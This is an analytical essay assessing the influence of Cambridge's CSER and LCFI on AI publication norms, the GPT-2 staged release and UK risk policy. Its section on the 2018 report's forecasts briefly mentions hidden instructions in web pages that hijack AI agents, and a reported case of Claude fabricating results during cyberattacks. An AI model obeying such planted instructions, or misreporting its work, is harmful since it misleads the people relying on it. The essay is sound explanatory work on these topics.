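Avin's role-playing game about the future of AI is a good example of that approach. Players act as the leaders of governments and companies and decide how much to spend on building AI, on making it safe and on other aims. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Avin, the American researcher Ross Gruetzemacher and others concluded from 43 sessions that races to build AI were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. The game can help officials think through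 a situation they have never faced, but it is poor evidence of what real leaders would do, because its designers decided which choices the players had and what those choices led to.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to build superintelligence, and that American belief in such a race could help to start one. His 2018 argument had concerned the effects of race rhetoric, and he now also disputed the facts behind it. This kind of work depends most on the programme, since companies that justify their speed by pointing to China have little reason to pay for it.

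The programme's home page describes its aims but lists no results, so its recent work is hard to separate from that of the two centres. The best-documented work from 2026 comes from LCFI's measurement researchers. Besides the *Nature* paper, Hernández-Orallo lists an article in *Science*, led by the European Union's AI Office, on matching the effort spent on evaluating AI to the size of the risk.

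### Technical alignment

Cambridge researchers' own history of the field shows how little alignment research the centres produced. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, picked out four prominent lines of technical work:

- Iterated amplification breaks a task that is too hard for people to supervise into smaller parts that they can check.
- Debate sets two AI systems against each other so that a human judge can spot the weak arguments.
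- Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network.
- Embedded agency is the mathematical study of how an AI system should reason about a world that contains the system itself.

They credited all four to researchers elsewhere, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for embedded agency. The list was not meant to be complete, but the authors would have had good reason to include a major result from their own university. They did cite Avin's game as a way to explore possible futures.

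The centres' contributions were smaller. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote a 2021 workshop paper on unwanted side effects, using SafeLife, a simple simulated world in which researchers can measure any damage an agent does to its surroundings while pursuing its goal. He had also co-written a 2020 paper with Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone of LCFI that mapped safety problems to the kinds of AI in which they arise. He was later one of many authors of *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of unsolved problems. Usman Anwar and David Krueger led the survey from Cambridge's engineering department, so it is not mainly the centres' achievement. The alignment research most plausibly funded by Leverhulme was done in Russell's group at Berkeley.

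The work closest to the mathematics of alignment was on decision theory. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019) and *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2020), Yang Liu and Price asked whether people can assign a probability to their own action while they are still deciding whether to do it. Suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee and think there is a 70 per cent chance that you will choose tea. A common way to measure such a belief is to ask what bets you would accept. But if someone offers you a large enough bet on coffee, you can choose coffee and win, so the bet changes your reasons for acting instead of revealing what you believed.

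Philosophers disagree about whether you can predict your own choice while deciding. Liu and Price argued that much of the dispute was about words. If you define a belief by the bets a person would accept, you cannot sensibly assign a probability to a choice you are still making. With a broader definition you can, but both sides agree that deciding what to do differs from predicting it as an outside observer would.

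The question matters for embedded agency, because an AI system that plans ahead may need to reason about its own future choices. Liu and Price also helped organise a series of conferences on decision theory and the future of AI, which brought philosophers and AI researchers together. The two papers are philosophy and offer no method for building or checking an AI system. Price had published on decision theory since the 1980s, so he would probably have written something similar without either centre.

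## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and its influence

The Malicious Use report of February 2018 examines how criminals, terrorists and governments could use AI to do harm. It is the only publication about AI that the University of Cambridge cited in its REF case study on CSER. The university credits the report with changing how AI companies publish their research. If the university is right, this change is probably the most direct effect either centre has had on the people who build AI.

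### The workshop and the authors

The report grew out of a two-day workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford in February 2017. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it, and LCFI helped to organise it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) lists 36 participants, including Tallinn, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, and specialists in computer security, drones and law. On the first day they heard talks, then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which defences seemed most useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to the participants and other experts.

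In its case study, the University of Cambridge presents the report as a product of "structured expert elicitation", a way of consulting experts that controls for their biases. Such methods typically ask experts for separate estimates before they hear one another's views. Brundage and colleagues do not describe using such a method. They describe talks, group discussions, a vote and comments on a draft, which are a sensible way to write a policy report but offer little protection against bias if most participants already agree. CSER's web page also calls the report a peer-reviewed paper, perhaps because outside experts commented on the draft.

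Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counts 26 authors from 14 institutions. She wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which partly funded the work. The authors' names appear in order of contribution, so the table gives their positions as well as their number.

| Institution | Authors | Places in the order of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 7 | 1, 6, 7, 15, 19, 20, 22 |
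| CSER | 4 | 2, 16, 17, 18 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3, 23, 26 |
| Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2 | 8, 13 |
| Endgame, a computer security company | 2 | 10, 11 |
| Others | 8 | 4, 5, 9, 12, 14, 21, 24, 25 |

Four of the report's authors, or 15 per cent, came from CSER, and one of them, Ó hÉigeartaigh, also represented LCFI. CSER probably did more than 15 per cent of the work, because Avin was the second author, but Oxford contributed more. Brundage would probably have written a similar report without CSER, since his own institute supplied seven authors and had a strong interest in the subject, though the report might have taken longer or covered less.

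### Why AI helps attackers

Brundage and colleagues considered only AI that existed in 2018 or might plausibly exist within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety. Very little of the report therefore concerns alignment.

The central argument is about costs. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal studies a particular person and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. It works better than sending the same crude message to everyone, but it takes skilled labour, so attackers have to choose between reaching many people and deceiving a few people well. Software that does the research and writing cheaply removes much of that choice. Brundage and colleagues drew three conclusions from this and other properties of AI:

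- Existing threats grow. More people can afford to carry out an attack, they can do it more often, and victims who were once not worth the effort become worthwhile. Some people may also be more willing to attack when software keeps them anonymous and far from the victim.
- New threats appear. AI can do things that no person could, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly or steering every drone in a large swarm. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. A few small changes to a picture of a stop sign can make a self-driving car's software mistake it for something else.
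- The typical attack changes. It becomes more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit a flaw in somebody's AI system.

The report applies these ideas to three kinds of security. Digital security covers attacks on computers and data. The report identified no publicly documented criminal attack that used AI, but it expected one soon, partly because security researchers had already built experimental tools. Physical security covers attacks with drones and other robots. The report expected attackers to gain on defenders in the near term because cheap drones were spreading widely, while defences were expensive and protected only a few places. Political security covers mass surveillance, forged recordings and targeted propaganda. The report's greatest concern was authoritarian states, but it said democracies could also lose the ability to hold truthful public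 debates.

Cheaper AI also helps defenders. Spam filters, for example, already protected millions of people at very little cost. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged this and did not settle which side would gain more in the long run. They guessed that people would be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from intrusion, but said they still disagreed about a lot. The report gives no probabilities, and its fictional scenarios were meant as illustrations, so its claims are harder to prove wrong.

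The Malicious Use report's main contribution was to bring scattered worries about hacking, drones and propaganda into a single argument. Cambridge slightly overstates its novelty by calling it the first major report on these combined risks. Brundage and colleagues mention a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan that covered similar ground, though it was narrower and paid more attention to American national security. Allen then became one of the Malicious Use report's 26 authors.

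### Four recommendations and a set of questions

Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses of AI.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take seriously that their work can do harm as well as good. They should let this influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee a harmful use.
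3. The field should borrow methods from subjects with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. Red-teaming was one example that the workshop's participants considered clearly valuable.
4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups, national security experts and the general public.

The report lists as a subject for further study whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publishing a result, or not publish it at all, for security reasons. None of its four recommendations calls for withholding research. The report describes several possible approaches. Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, as some computer security researchers and biologists do. A company could run a system on its own computers and let customers use it without giving them a copy. Developers could also share a dangerous result only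 with organisations that met certain standards.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also stressed the benefits of openness and warned that companies might use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive was commercial. Its closing assessment nevertheless urged people to start "experimenting with novel openness models" where appropriate. Cambridge can therefore say that the report encouraged experiments with withholding research, but not that it set a rule.

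### Who cited the report

An undated entry on the website of UPDF, a maker of document software, lists 778 citations for the report by Brundage and colleagues. Other indexes may well give a different number. A count that large for a policy report is evidence that many researchers knew of the work. It is weak evidence that the report changed what they thought, because academics often cite a well-known report in their opening paragraph just to establish that a problem exists.

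Cambridge's case study gives two examples of official reports that cite the Malicious Use report. One is *AI in the UK* (2018), by a House of Lords committee. It opens with a story about an ordinary day in a world full of AI, in which you receive an email from your partner asking for your bank login details and suspect that it is fake. Footnote 9 explains that AI could help criminals produce such emails in bulk, and cites the Malicious Use report. None of the committee's recommendations depends on this citation. The Malicious Use report also had little time to influence the committee, because it came out less than three weeks before the committee sent its own report to be printed on 13 March 2018.

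The same document contains better evidence of the Cambridge centres' influence, but the CSER case study omits it. In November 2017, LCFI researchers told committee members visiting Cambridge that AI researchers could be naive about how others might use their work. The LCFI researchers suggested that about 1 per cent of AI research, on applications with a high risk of misuse, should not be published. The committee asked two outside experts about this proposal. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, preferred principles and guidelines to fixed rules, and Chris Hankin of Imperial College London agreed.

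The House of Lords committee then recommended that funders require AI researchers to explain how others might misuse their work and what they would do to prevent it. It did not endorse withholding research. One of the questions that led to this recommendation was first raised during the visit, so a conversation in Cambridge seems to have influenced the recommendation more than the footnote did.

The other example is footnote 3 of *AI: Using standards to mitigate risks*, from the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, which the US Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency led. In its main text, the University of Cambridge describes this as a citation by "US Government Departments". The programme brings government analysts together with people from private companies, so its reports are closer to a study group's work than to official policy. Cambridge does not explain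 what the footnote supports, and the footnote may only suggest further reading.

The report also prompted CSER to run a series of workshops with the Alan Turing Institute and the British defence ministry's science laboratory on "epistemic security", a society's ability to tell what is true. Belfield, one of the CSER co-authors, wrote that members of the team had advised several governments and companies on the report's recommendations. These results are more substantial than either footnote, though they are clearer evidence of interest in the subject than of any change in policy.

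### GPT-2

Cambridge's strongest claim of influence concerns OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, which was new at the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not release the full model because of concerns about malicious uses, but would release a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

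OpenAI did not decide to release the model in stages until May 2019, according to MIT Technology Review. It then published larger and larger versions. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
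| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

The gaps between versions gave OpenAI time to look for misuse before releasing a larger one. OpenAI also gave selected research institutions access to the full model so they could study its effects. In August it wrote that it might change its plans for the full model if its partners found a problem or somebody misused the half-size version. When it released the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

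Many AI researchers disliked OpenAI's original decision to withhold the model. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and others objected that academics could not properly check results without the model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching organisation fast.ai published the next day, made a case for releasing it. It left open whether OpenAI had been right, but argued that the reasons for release had received too little careful attention.

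The most practical objection was that other people could build the same model. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, three months before OpenAI released the original. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen this problem, noting that others often reproduced new AI methods within days or weeks and asking whether restrictions could work without a large enough technical lead. OpenAI's lead with GPT-2 was about six months, which allowed some research on detecting machine-written text but was too short to keep the model from a determined attacker.

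The lack of visible misuse could mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the delay helped, so it does not show whether OpenAI was right to delay GPT-2's release. GPT-2 was also much less capable than later models, and a propagandist in 2019 could probably have got better results by hiring people. OpenAI, judging its own decision, concluded that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating.

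### Whether the report caused the decision

The University of Cambridge wrote in its case study that OpenAI had delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation" and that the decision led to debate and changes in behaviour across the AI community. The university also credited CSER with changing international norms on publishing AI research, both in the case study and in a shorter public summary.

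Both claims overstate CSER's role, since most of the authors worked elsewhere and the report raised withholding research mainly as a question. The only evidence Cambridge lists is a testimonial from a manager at the Partnership on AI, who could describe the debate that followed but probably had no inside knowledge of why OpenAI made its decision. Belfield was more careful than his university. He listed GPT-2 and a call from the Association for Computing Machinery for reviewers to consider the social impact of research among several promising developments since the report, but did not claim to have caused either.

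The best evidence connecting the report to OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is that several people were involved in both. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI co-wrote the report with Brundage, who moved from Oxford to OpenAI in 2018, and all three co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Amanda Askell, who had attended the 2017 workshop, later helped write OpenAI's account of the release. OpenAI also made two choices that closely matched options in the report: it assessed risks before publication and shared the full model with selected partners.

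OpenAI could also have influenced the report, because its staff helped to write it. In January 2016, weeks after the company was founded, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Elon Musk in an email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. In April 2018, seven weeks after the report, OpenAI said in its new charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. The company may have drawn on the workshop when it wrote the charter, but Sutskever sent his email a year before the workshop.

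There were other pressures in the same direction. Belfield says political manipulation drew attention partly because of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had used the personal data of millions of Facebook users. OpenAI also had a growing commercial reason to keep its best models to itself. In March 2019, a month after it announced GPT-2, it created a company that could take money from investors.

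OpenAI would probably have withheld the full model in February 2019 even without the report. The report may well have influenced how OpenAI withheld it, by giving staff a set of options and a respectable precedent in computer security. It also influenced the public argument. The fast.ai article quoted the report's recommendations and used them to frame its discussion. This is good independent evidence because the article's author had no part in Cambridge's case study.

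CSER deserves only part of the credit for either effect. None of the people known to have taken these ideas into OpenAI came from Cambridge. Avin contributed indirectly, by helping to run the workshop and write the text that Brundage, Clark and Amodei knew well.

### The Partnership on AI's publication norms

After GPT-2's release, members of the CSER team worked with the Partnership on AI to develop more detailed guidance about publishing research. This claim is better supported than the one about OpenAI, because the Partnership's manager was in a good position to know who had contributed. The Partnership published six recommendations in May 2021, after consulting researchers from many organisations. It asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in papers, research managers to consider those harms early in a project, and conferences to assess them during peer review.

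The recommendations were voluntary and mostly concerned academic papers. They were for more thought and more disclosure, and included no test for deciding which results to keep secret. By 2021 the most capable language models were reaching the public mainly as commercial products, whose developers did not need a conference's approval. The 2020 conference requirement that Sundaram praised also became less prominent in 2021, when the organisers replaced the separate statement on social effects with questions in a longer checklist.

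### The forecasts in hindsight

The University of Cambridge (2018) said the Malicious Use report forecast rapid growth in cybercrime, misuse of drones and political "bots" over the next decade. The report itself covered only the five years to early 2023. Its main forecasts about digital attacks have largely come true, but the best-documented cases came after that period.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its Claude model to break into at least 17 organisations, steal their data and decide how much money to demand. It also described a seller of malicious software who seemed unable to write it without AI. Both cases fit the 2018 report's prediction that AI would let more people carry out attacks that once needed a skilled team. That November Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets.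 It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded and the model sometimes fabricated results.

Fraud using forged voices and faces has also closely matched the report's predictions. Brundage and colleagues suggested that software might one day pass for another person in a video chat. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which criminals impersonated senior colleagues.

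The record for political manipulation is more mixed. In April 2025 Anthropic described a business that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts on social media. Claude decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts, a degree of automation that the report had anticipated. But none of the content spread widely, and OpenAI has found similarly small audiences for many of the operations it has stopped. Propaganda has become much cheaper to produce, but it is still hard to get people to notice it. The report paid less attention to this difficulty, although it did say that it was unclear how far political bots succeeded in changing opinions.

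The report's forecasts about physical attacks have been the least accurate. Armies have used AI-guided drones far more than terrorists have, and attacks like the report's hypothetical one, in which a cleaning robot assassinates a minister, have not become common. The report correctly predicted that attackers would exploit weaknesses in AI systems, but its main examples were altered images and corrupted training data. A major problem for today's AI agents is hidden instructions in the web pages and emails they read. The report could hardly have foreseen this, because language models could not yet follow instructions in 2018.

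The prediction that attacks would become harder to trace also needs qualifying. Anthropic could investigate these cases because the attackers used a service it ran on its own computers. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave the developer no record of their use. The published cases therefore probably understate the use of freely available models, and they come from companies that choose what to disclose.

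The report's accurate forecasts don't prove that it had any influence, and not all of them were original. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a program that wrote personalised phishing messages on Twitter. But the report was broadly right about the economics of digital attacks several years before most policymakers had heard of language models. That is a reason to take its contributors' judgement seriously, and it counts in favour of the two institutes that brought them together.

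### Release practice since GPT-2

Few developers now release a language model in steadily larger versions the way OpenAI did in 2019, but the options that Brundage and colleagues raised are still in wider use. Since GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI has kept most of its strongest models on its own computers and sold access to them, and Anthropic and Google do much the same. The leading companies also test their models for dangerous abilities before release, often with outside experts, and publish some of the results.

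The commercial motive is enough to explain much of this. When OpenAI chose to sell access to GPT-3, it wrote that doing so would help pay for its research and make misuse easier to stop. Companies were already offering AI services this way when Brundage and colleagues wrote the 2018 report, which presented the practice as a model to study.

Sharing only with a trusted group has proved unreliable. In early 2023 Meta offered its first Llama models only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them online within about a week. Many developers, including Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have since published capable models for anyone to download. There is no general norm against releasing powerful models, and developers cannot take back copies of a model they have published.

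The narrower norm that developers should examine the risks before they publish has survived. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what an attacker could do with it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. The 2018 report had suggested a very similar assessment before publication, although by 2025 regulators and many other researchers were also asking for such tests.

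The report's warning about excuses also remains relevant. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size, design and training data secret, citing both competition and safety. Brundage and colleagues had asked developers to explain such decisions publicly so that others could judge them, but OpenAI's explanation did not show which reason had mattered more.

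## Whether the centres changed government policy on risk and AI

OpenAI did not publish the discussions behind its GPT-2 decision, so outsiders can only guess how much the Malicious Use report contributed to them. Governments leave better records, including ministers' answers in Parliament, officials' formal replies to committees, and public consultations. These can be used to check the claim in Cambridge's REF case study that CSER had "a significant effect on UK and international policy".

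### How to test a claim of influence

Four questions help to test whether a research centre changed a government's decision:

1. Did the centre make its proposal before the government decided?
2. Does the official text use the proposal?
3. Do the people who made the decision credit the centre?
4. What else could have caused the same decision?

Suppose a researcher urges officials to assess risks over five years instead of two, and the officials' next assessment covers five. The matching number is better evidence that the researcher influenced them than a matching phrase such as "long-term thinking", which anyone might use. A statement from the official who made the change would be better still. But the matching number is much weaker evidence if several other advisers also asked for five years.

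An invitation to a meeting shows only that a researcher had a chance to influence somebody. Sam Hilton, who worked for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, complained that policy organisations often present their meetings and press mentions as impact. He gave each of the group's successes two scores in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, which he wrote as weeatquince (2025). Attribution is the group's share of all the useful work that outsiders did to bring about the change, so all the organisations' shares add up to 100 per cent. The counterfactual score is the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. If ten organisations each take a necessary step, each can claim a counterfactual score of 100 per cent, even though their average attribution is 10 per cent.

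### The parliamentary group and Lord Bird's bill

*Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018) recommended setting up an all-party parliamentary group for future generations. These groups are made up of MPs and peers who share an interest in a subject, and they have official status but no powers or public funding. The paper also recommended a law requiring the government to explain the long-term risks of each bill it proposed, and eventually a select committee on future generations. Natalie Jones was then a Cambridge PhD student and a CSER affiliate.

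According to its own history, the group came from a recommendation in the paper. But the paper came out on 1 February 2018, after Cambridge students had created the group in October 2017 and launched it in Parliament on 22 January. The students probably worked from an early version. CSER announced at the launch that the group had grown out of a student research project.

The University of Cambridge wrote that CSER researchers created the parliamentary group, but CSER and the group both credited students, with CSER's support. Still, the secretariat member who said the group would not exist without CSER's research was probably right, since a CSER affiliate helped to propose it and CSER hosted its staff for the first year. Others were working on similar ideas. *Giving Tomorrow's Citizens A Voice Today* (2017), from the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, describes a debate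 the foundation organised that April on whether Britain needed a commissioner for future generations. But there is no sign that anyone else was about to start a parliamentary group.

MPs and peers can found such a group without a government decision. The APPG for Future Generations wrote in its impact report for March 2019 to May 2020 that it had "not yet caused any actual changes to UK government policy". This is compatible with the testimonial, which was about why the group existed rather than what it had achieved. It fits less well with the University of Cambridge's statement that the group was "already having an effect" in policymaking circles. The university's examples were advice to civil servants and mentions in parliamentary debates, which are signs of attention rather than policy change.

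Cambridge also claimed that CSER had inspired a bill. Lord Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell, became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and visited CSER the next month. His bill would have made the government plan for future generations. One MP who supported it said that after every general election, the government would have had to publish a national risk assessment looking 25 years ahead. CSER researchers advised on the drafting. According to Cambridge, Bird confirmed that neither his campaign nor the draft bill would have existed without the centre.

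Bird is well placed to say what influenced the bill, because he decided to introduce it. But he was also co-chair of a group that CSER had helped to start, and Cambridge paraphrased his statement instead of quoting it. He could also have taken the basic idea from Wales rather than Cambridge, since Wales had passed a law on the well-being of future generations in 2015 and appointed a commissioner.

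In March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill as it stood. According to the *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021), the group's staff helped redraft it to appeal to the Conservative majority. Bird introduced the new version in May 2021, and only three peers spoke against it in the main debate. Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, introduced a similar bill in the Commons that June. Neither bill became law, which is typical of bills from individual members.

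The group nearly disappeared. It had trouble raising money, and by 2023 it relied on one full-time employee, Caroline Baylon. She had to stop work in early 2024 because of a family emergency, and the group lost its official registration that March. It registered again and resumed its events in November 2025. Cambridge's REF case study also mentioned an inquiry into long-term policymaking that the group and CSER launched in late 2019. The group had not published the results by December 2025.

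### The House of Lords committee on risk

The group's first clear success was a House of Lords inquiry into how Britain assesses and plans for risk. Rees proposed it in 2020, when peers suggested 24 subjects for special one-year inquiries. The Lords Liaison Committee, which chooses between such proposals, shortlisted his in June, according to its *Decisions Document* (2020). The committee's *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020) shows that he presented it in July and began by calling Covid-19 a wake-up call. The House approved his inquiry and one on sport on 29 July, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes debates. Hilton dates the success to April 2020, but at that point it can only have been an informal promise.

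Rees clearly influenced this decision, because the House adopted a proposal with his name on it. The parliamentary group worked with him, and 16 of its other members supported the idea. CSER's contribution is harder to separate from his. Rees had been writing about catastrophic risk since 2003 and was already a peer, so he could have made the proposal without CSER. But the group's staff wrote that nobody else was calling for an inquiry into risk management in general, and CSER had helped to create the group.

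The pandemic was probably the reason an inquiry into risk was chosen. Lord McFall, who announced the choice, called the inquiry "highly pertinent given our current circumstances". Parliament had been preoccupied with Brexit a year before Rees asked for it.

CSER was well represented once the inquiry began. Three of the twelve members of the House of Lords committee that produced *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) declared links with the centre: Rees and two visiting researchers, Lord Triesman and Lord Browne. Browne had supplied a testimonial for CSER's REF case study. Simon Beard of CSER and Cave of LCFI appeared as witnesses at the same session. According to CSER, Catherine Rhodes, then its executive director, gave evidence on biosecurity. But the committee heard 85 witnesses, including two from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and received 99 written submissions.

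The committee's recommendations suggest that it treated CSER as one expert adviser among many. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, proposed a way to define and classify extreme risks. The committee instead recommended sorting risks into categories devised by Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher who had also given evidence.

Another submission matched the report more closely. Writing as a CSER affiliate, Hilton told the committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the National Security Risk Assessment, the confidential document behind the public National Risk Register, did not sufficiently explore risks that were unlikely but would do enormous damage. The committee also found a bias against such risks. It is hard to give Hilton much of the credit, because the pandemic had made the weakness obvious. The government's register had suggested that a new infectious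 disease might kill up to 100 people. When peers debated the report in January 2023, the opening speaker put Covid-19 deaths at 211,000 (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* called for several changes to the assessment:

- It should look five years ahead, and 15 years ahead for the most serious, least likely and slowest-moving risks.
- It should describe several ways a disaster could unfold, including how one failure might lead to others.
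- It should compare risks by how vulnerable the country is to them as well as by how likely they are.
- The government should publish it except where doing so would directly threaten national security.

The committee's members also read a confidential version of the assessment and held two private conversations with ministers about possible changes. Rees and the two visiting researchers may have had more influence in those conversations than in the published report, but outsiders cannot check this.

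In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report, which committed them to very little. The parliamentary group had cited research suggesting that governments carry out about 40 per cent of select committees' recommendations.

### "Future Proof" and the government's review

The government had already promised to review its risk assessment and write a resilience strategy by the time the Lords committee reported, which limits the credit each outside group can claim.

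| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | Cabinet Office staff tell Hilton privately that they will review the assessment's methods |
| February 2021 | The parliamentary group launches a paper by Hilton and Baylon on risk management |
| March 2021 | The government publicly promises a review and a resilience strategy |
| June 2021 | The Centre for Long-Term Resilience publishes "Future Proof", and the government commissions research from the Royal Academy of Engineering |
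| July 2021 | Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible, invites evidence for the strategy |
| December 2021 | The Lords committee publishes its report |
| December 2022 | The government publishes its Resilience Framework |
| July 2025 | The next government publishes its Resilience Action Plan |

Hilton and Baylon have the strongest claim to have influenced the Integrated Review, the defence and foreign policy document that contained the March 2021 promise. They wrote their paper as CSER research affiliates, after interviewing civil servants. The deputy national security adviser later sent Hilton a letter saying that his work had contributed to the review. Such letters are partly a courtesy, but the adviser was in a position to know.

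Brian and Hilton gave the parliamentary group 85 per cent of the credit for the promise and estimated a 67 per cent chance that it would not have happened otherwise. They acknowledged that their success had come easily, so officials might have been planning a review anyway. In a later retrospective, Hilton lowered the attribution to 50 per cent, because other organisations had also worked to get the recommendations adopted, and downgraded the value of the change from high to medium. His scores are for the parliamentary group, so CSER's share must be smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has distributed much of Tallinn's money, paid for the research.

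Hilton lowered his assessment of a success in Scotland further. In 2021 the group had claimed 95 per cent of the credit for the Scottish Government's plan to appoint a future generations commissioner. By the end of 2025 he had cut this to 45 per cent and thought the plan was unlikely to become law. These changes are a reason to be cautious about impact reports written soon after an event, including Cambridge's.

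"Future Proof" covered biosecurity, AI and government risk management. Its lead authors were the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. According to the think tank, Mercer and Dannreuther were also CSER research affiliates. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) called the report required reading for world leaders and took its headline from one of the report's main proposals. Other proposals were more technical, such as keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

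The report appeared three months after the government promised a resilience strategy, so it cannot have caused that promise, but it could have shaped the strategy's contents. Brian and Hilton thought that Mordaunt's speech inviting evidence borrowed the report's central themes, and wrote that she had mentioned the work of both CSER and Oxford's institute. In the published text, *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021*, Mordaunt (2021) said the government needed to follow work on existential risk by organisations like the Oxford institute, but she did not name CSER.

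In the same speech, Mordaunt called for a "whole-of-society approach" to resilience, five months before the Lords committee published a report recommending one. The government's later use of the phrase is therefore no evidence that the committee persuaded it.

### From the 2022 framework to the 2025 plan

CSER tried to shape the resilience strategy directly through *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), which eight researchers submitted to the Cabinet Office that September. When a peer asked in 2022 what the strategy would draw on, the government listed international practice, recent crises, and reports from parliamentary committees and other bodies, according to Parallel Parliament. The peer was interested in a report from the Institute for Government, another think tank. The reply makes it plausible that CSER's evidence played some part, but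 the same is true of dozens of other submissions.

The government published the result as the Resilience Framework in December 2022 and has also changed the National Risk Register. Hilton found the newer versions of the register more detailed and less dependent on a single "reasonable worst case" for each risk. They also assess some risks over five years instead of two. He and Baylon had raised both points, and the Lords committee had made similar recommendations. The move to five years is the closest match between an official text and a proposal from people linked to CSER.

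The Royal Academy of Engineering has at least as good a claim to credit for these changes. The government commissioned it to advise on this subject in June 2021, before the Lords committee reported. The engineers who studied the method for the Cabinet Office probably influenced its technical details more than an outside paper did. The Hilton paper may have contributed indirectly by helping to bring about that commission.

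The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was an ally of CSER but also had a competing claim to the credit. Its leaders had CSER affiliations, but it had its own staff and kept working on the subject after "Future Proof". Its head of risk management policy appears as a witness in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023). Hilton credited organisations like this one with following up government promises, which often go unfulfilled otherwise.

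Even Ord and Dannreuther acknowledged that Covid-19 had helped their cause, calling the government's interest in extreme risks "new-found" and urging it to seize the opportunity the pandemic had created. The government would probably have made only minor changes to its risk assessment without the pandemic. If CSER had not existed, it would very probably still have written a resilience strategy, but one slightly less likely to include longer time horizons and with less attention to extreme risks.

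Other proposals made little progress. The Cabinet Office now has a head of resilience, but the post lacks the legal powers that campaigners wanted. In 2023 the government promised to invite outside experts to challenge its risk assessment, but by the end of 2025 Hilton had seen no evidence that it had done so. The public register still left out supervolcanoes and AI risk, two subjects that CSER had studied, although the government discussed AI in its separate Chronic Risks Analysis.

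In the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, the Labour government again promised outside scrutiny and testing by people told to find flaws. A minister had used similar language that January, in a statement that also linked the government's plans for emergency exercises to the public inquiry into Covid-19, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Resilience and Preparedness* (2025). Much of what ministers announced with the plan had little to do with existential risk. Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan* lists £4.2 billion for flood defences, £370 million for telecoms security and an academy to train 4,000 people a year.

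The connection with CSER was very weak by this point. More than four years had passed since the Hilton paper, a different party was in power, and a public inquiry had examined the country's failures in detail. One of the Lords committee's main concerns was unresolved. In a 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *National Resilience*, an MP complained that nobody in government had the job of telling the public what threats it faced and what to do about them.

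### European AI policy

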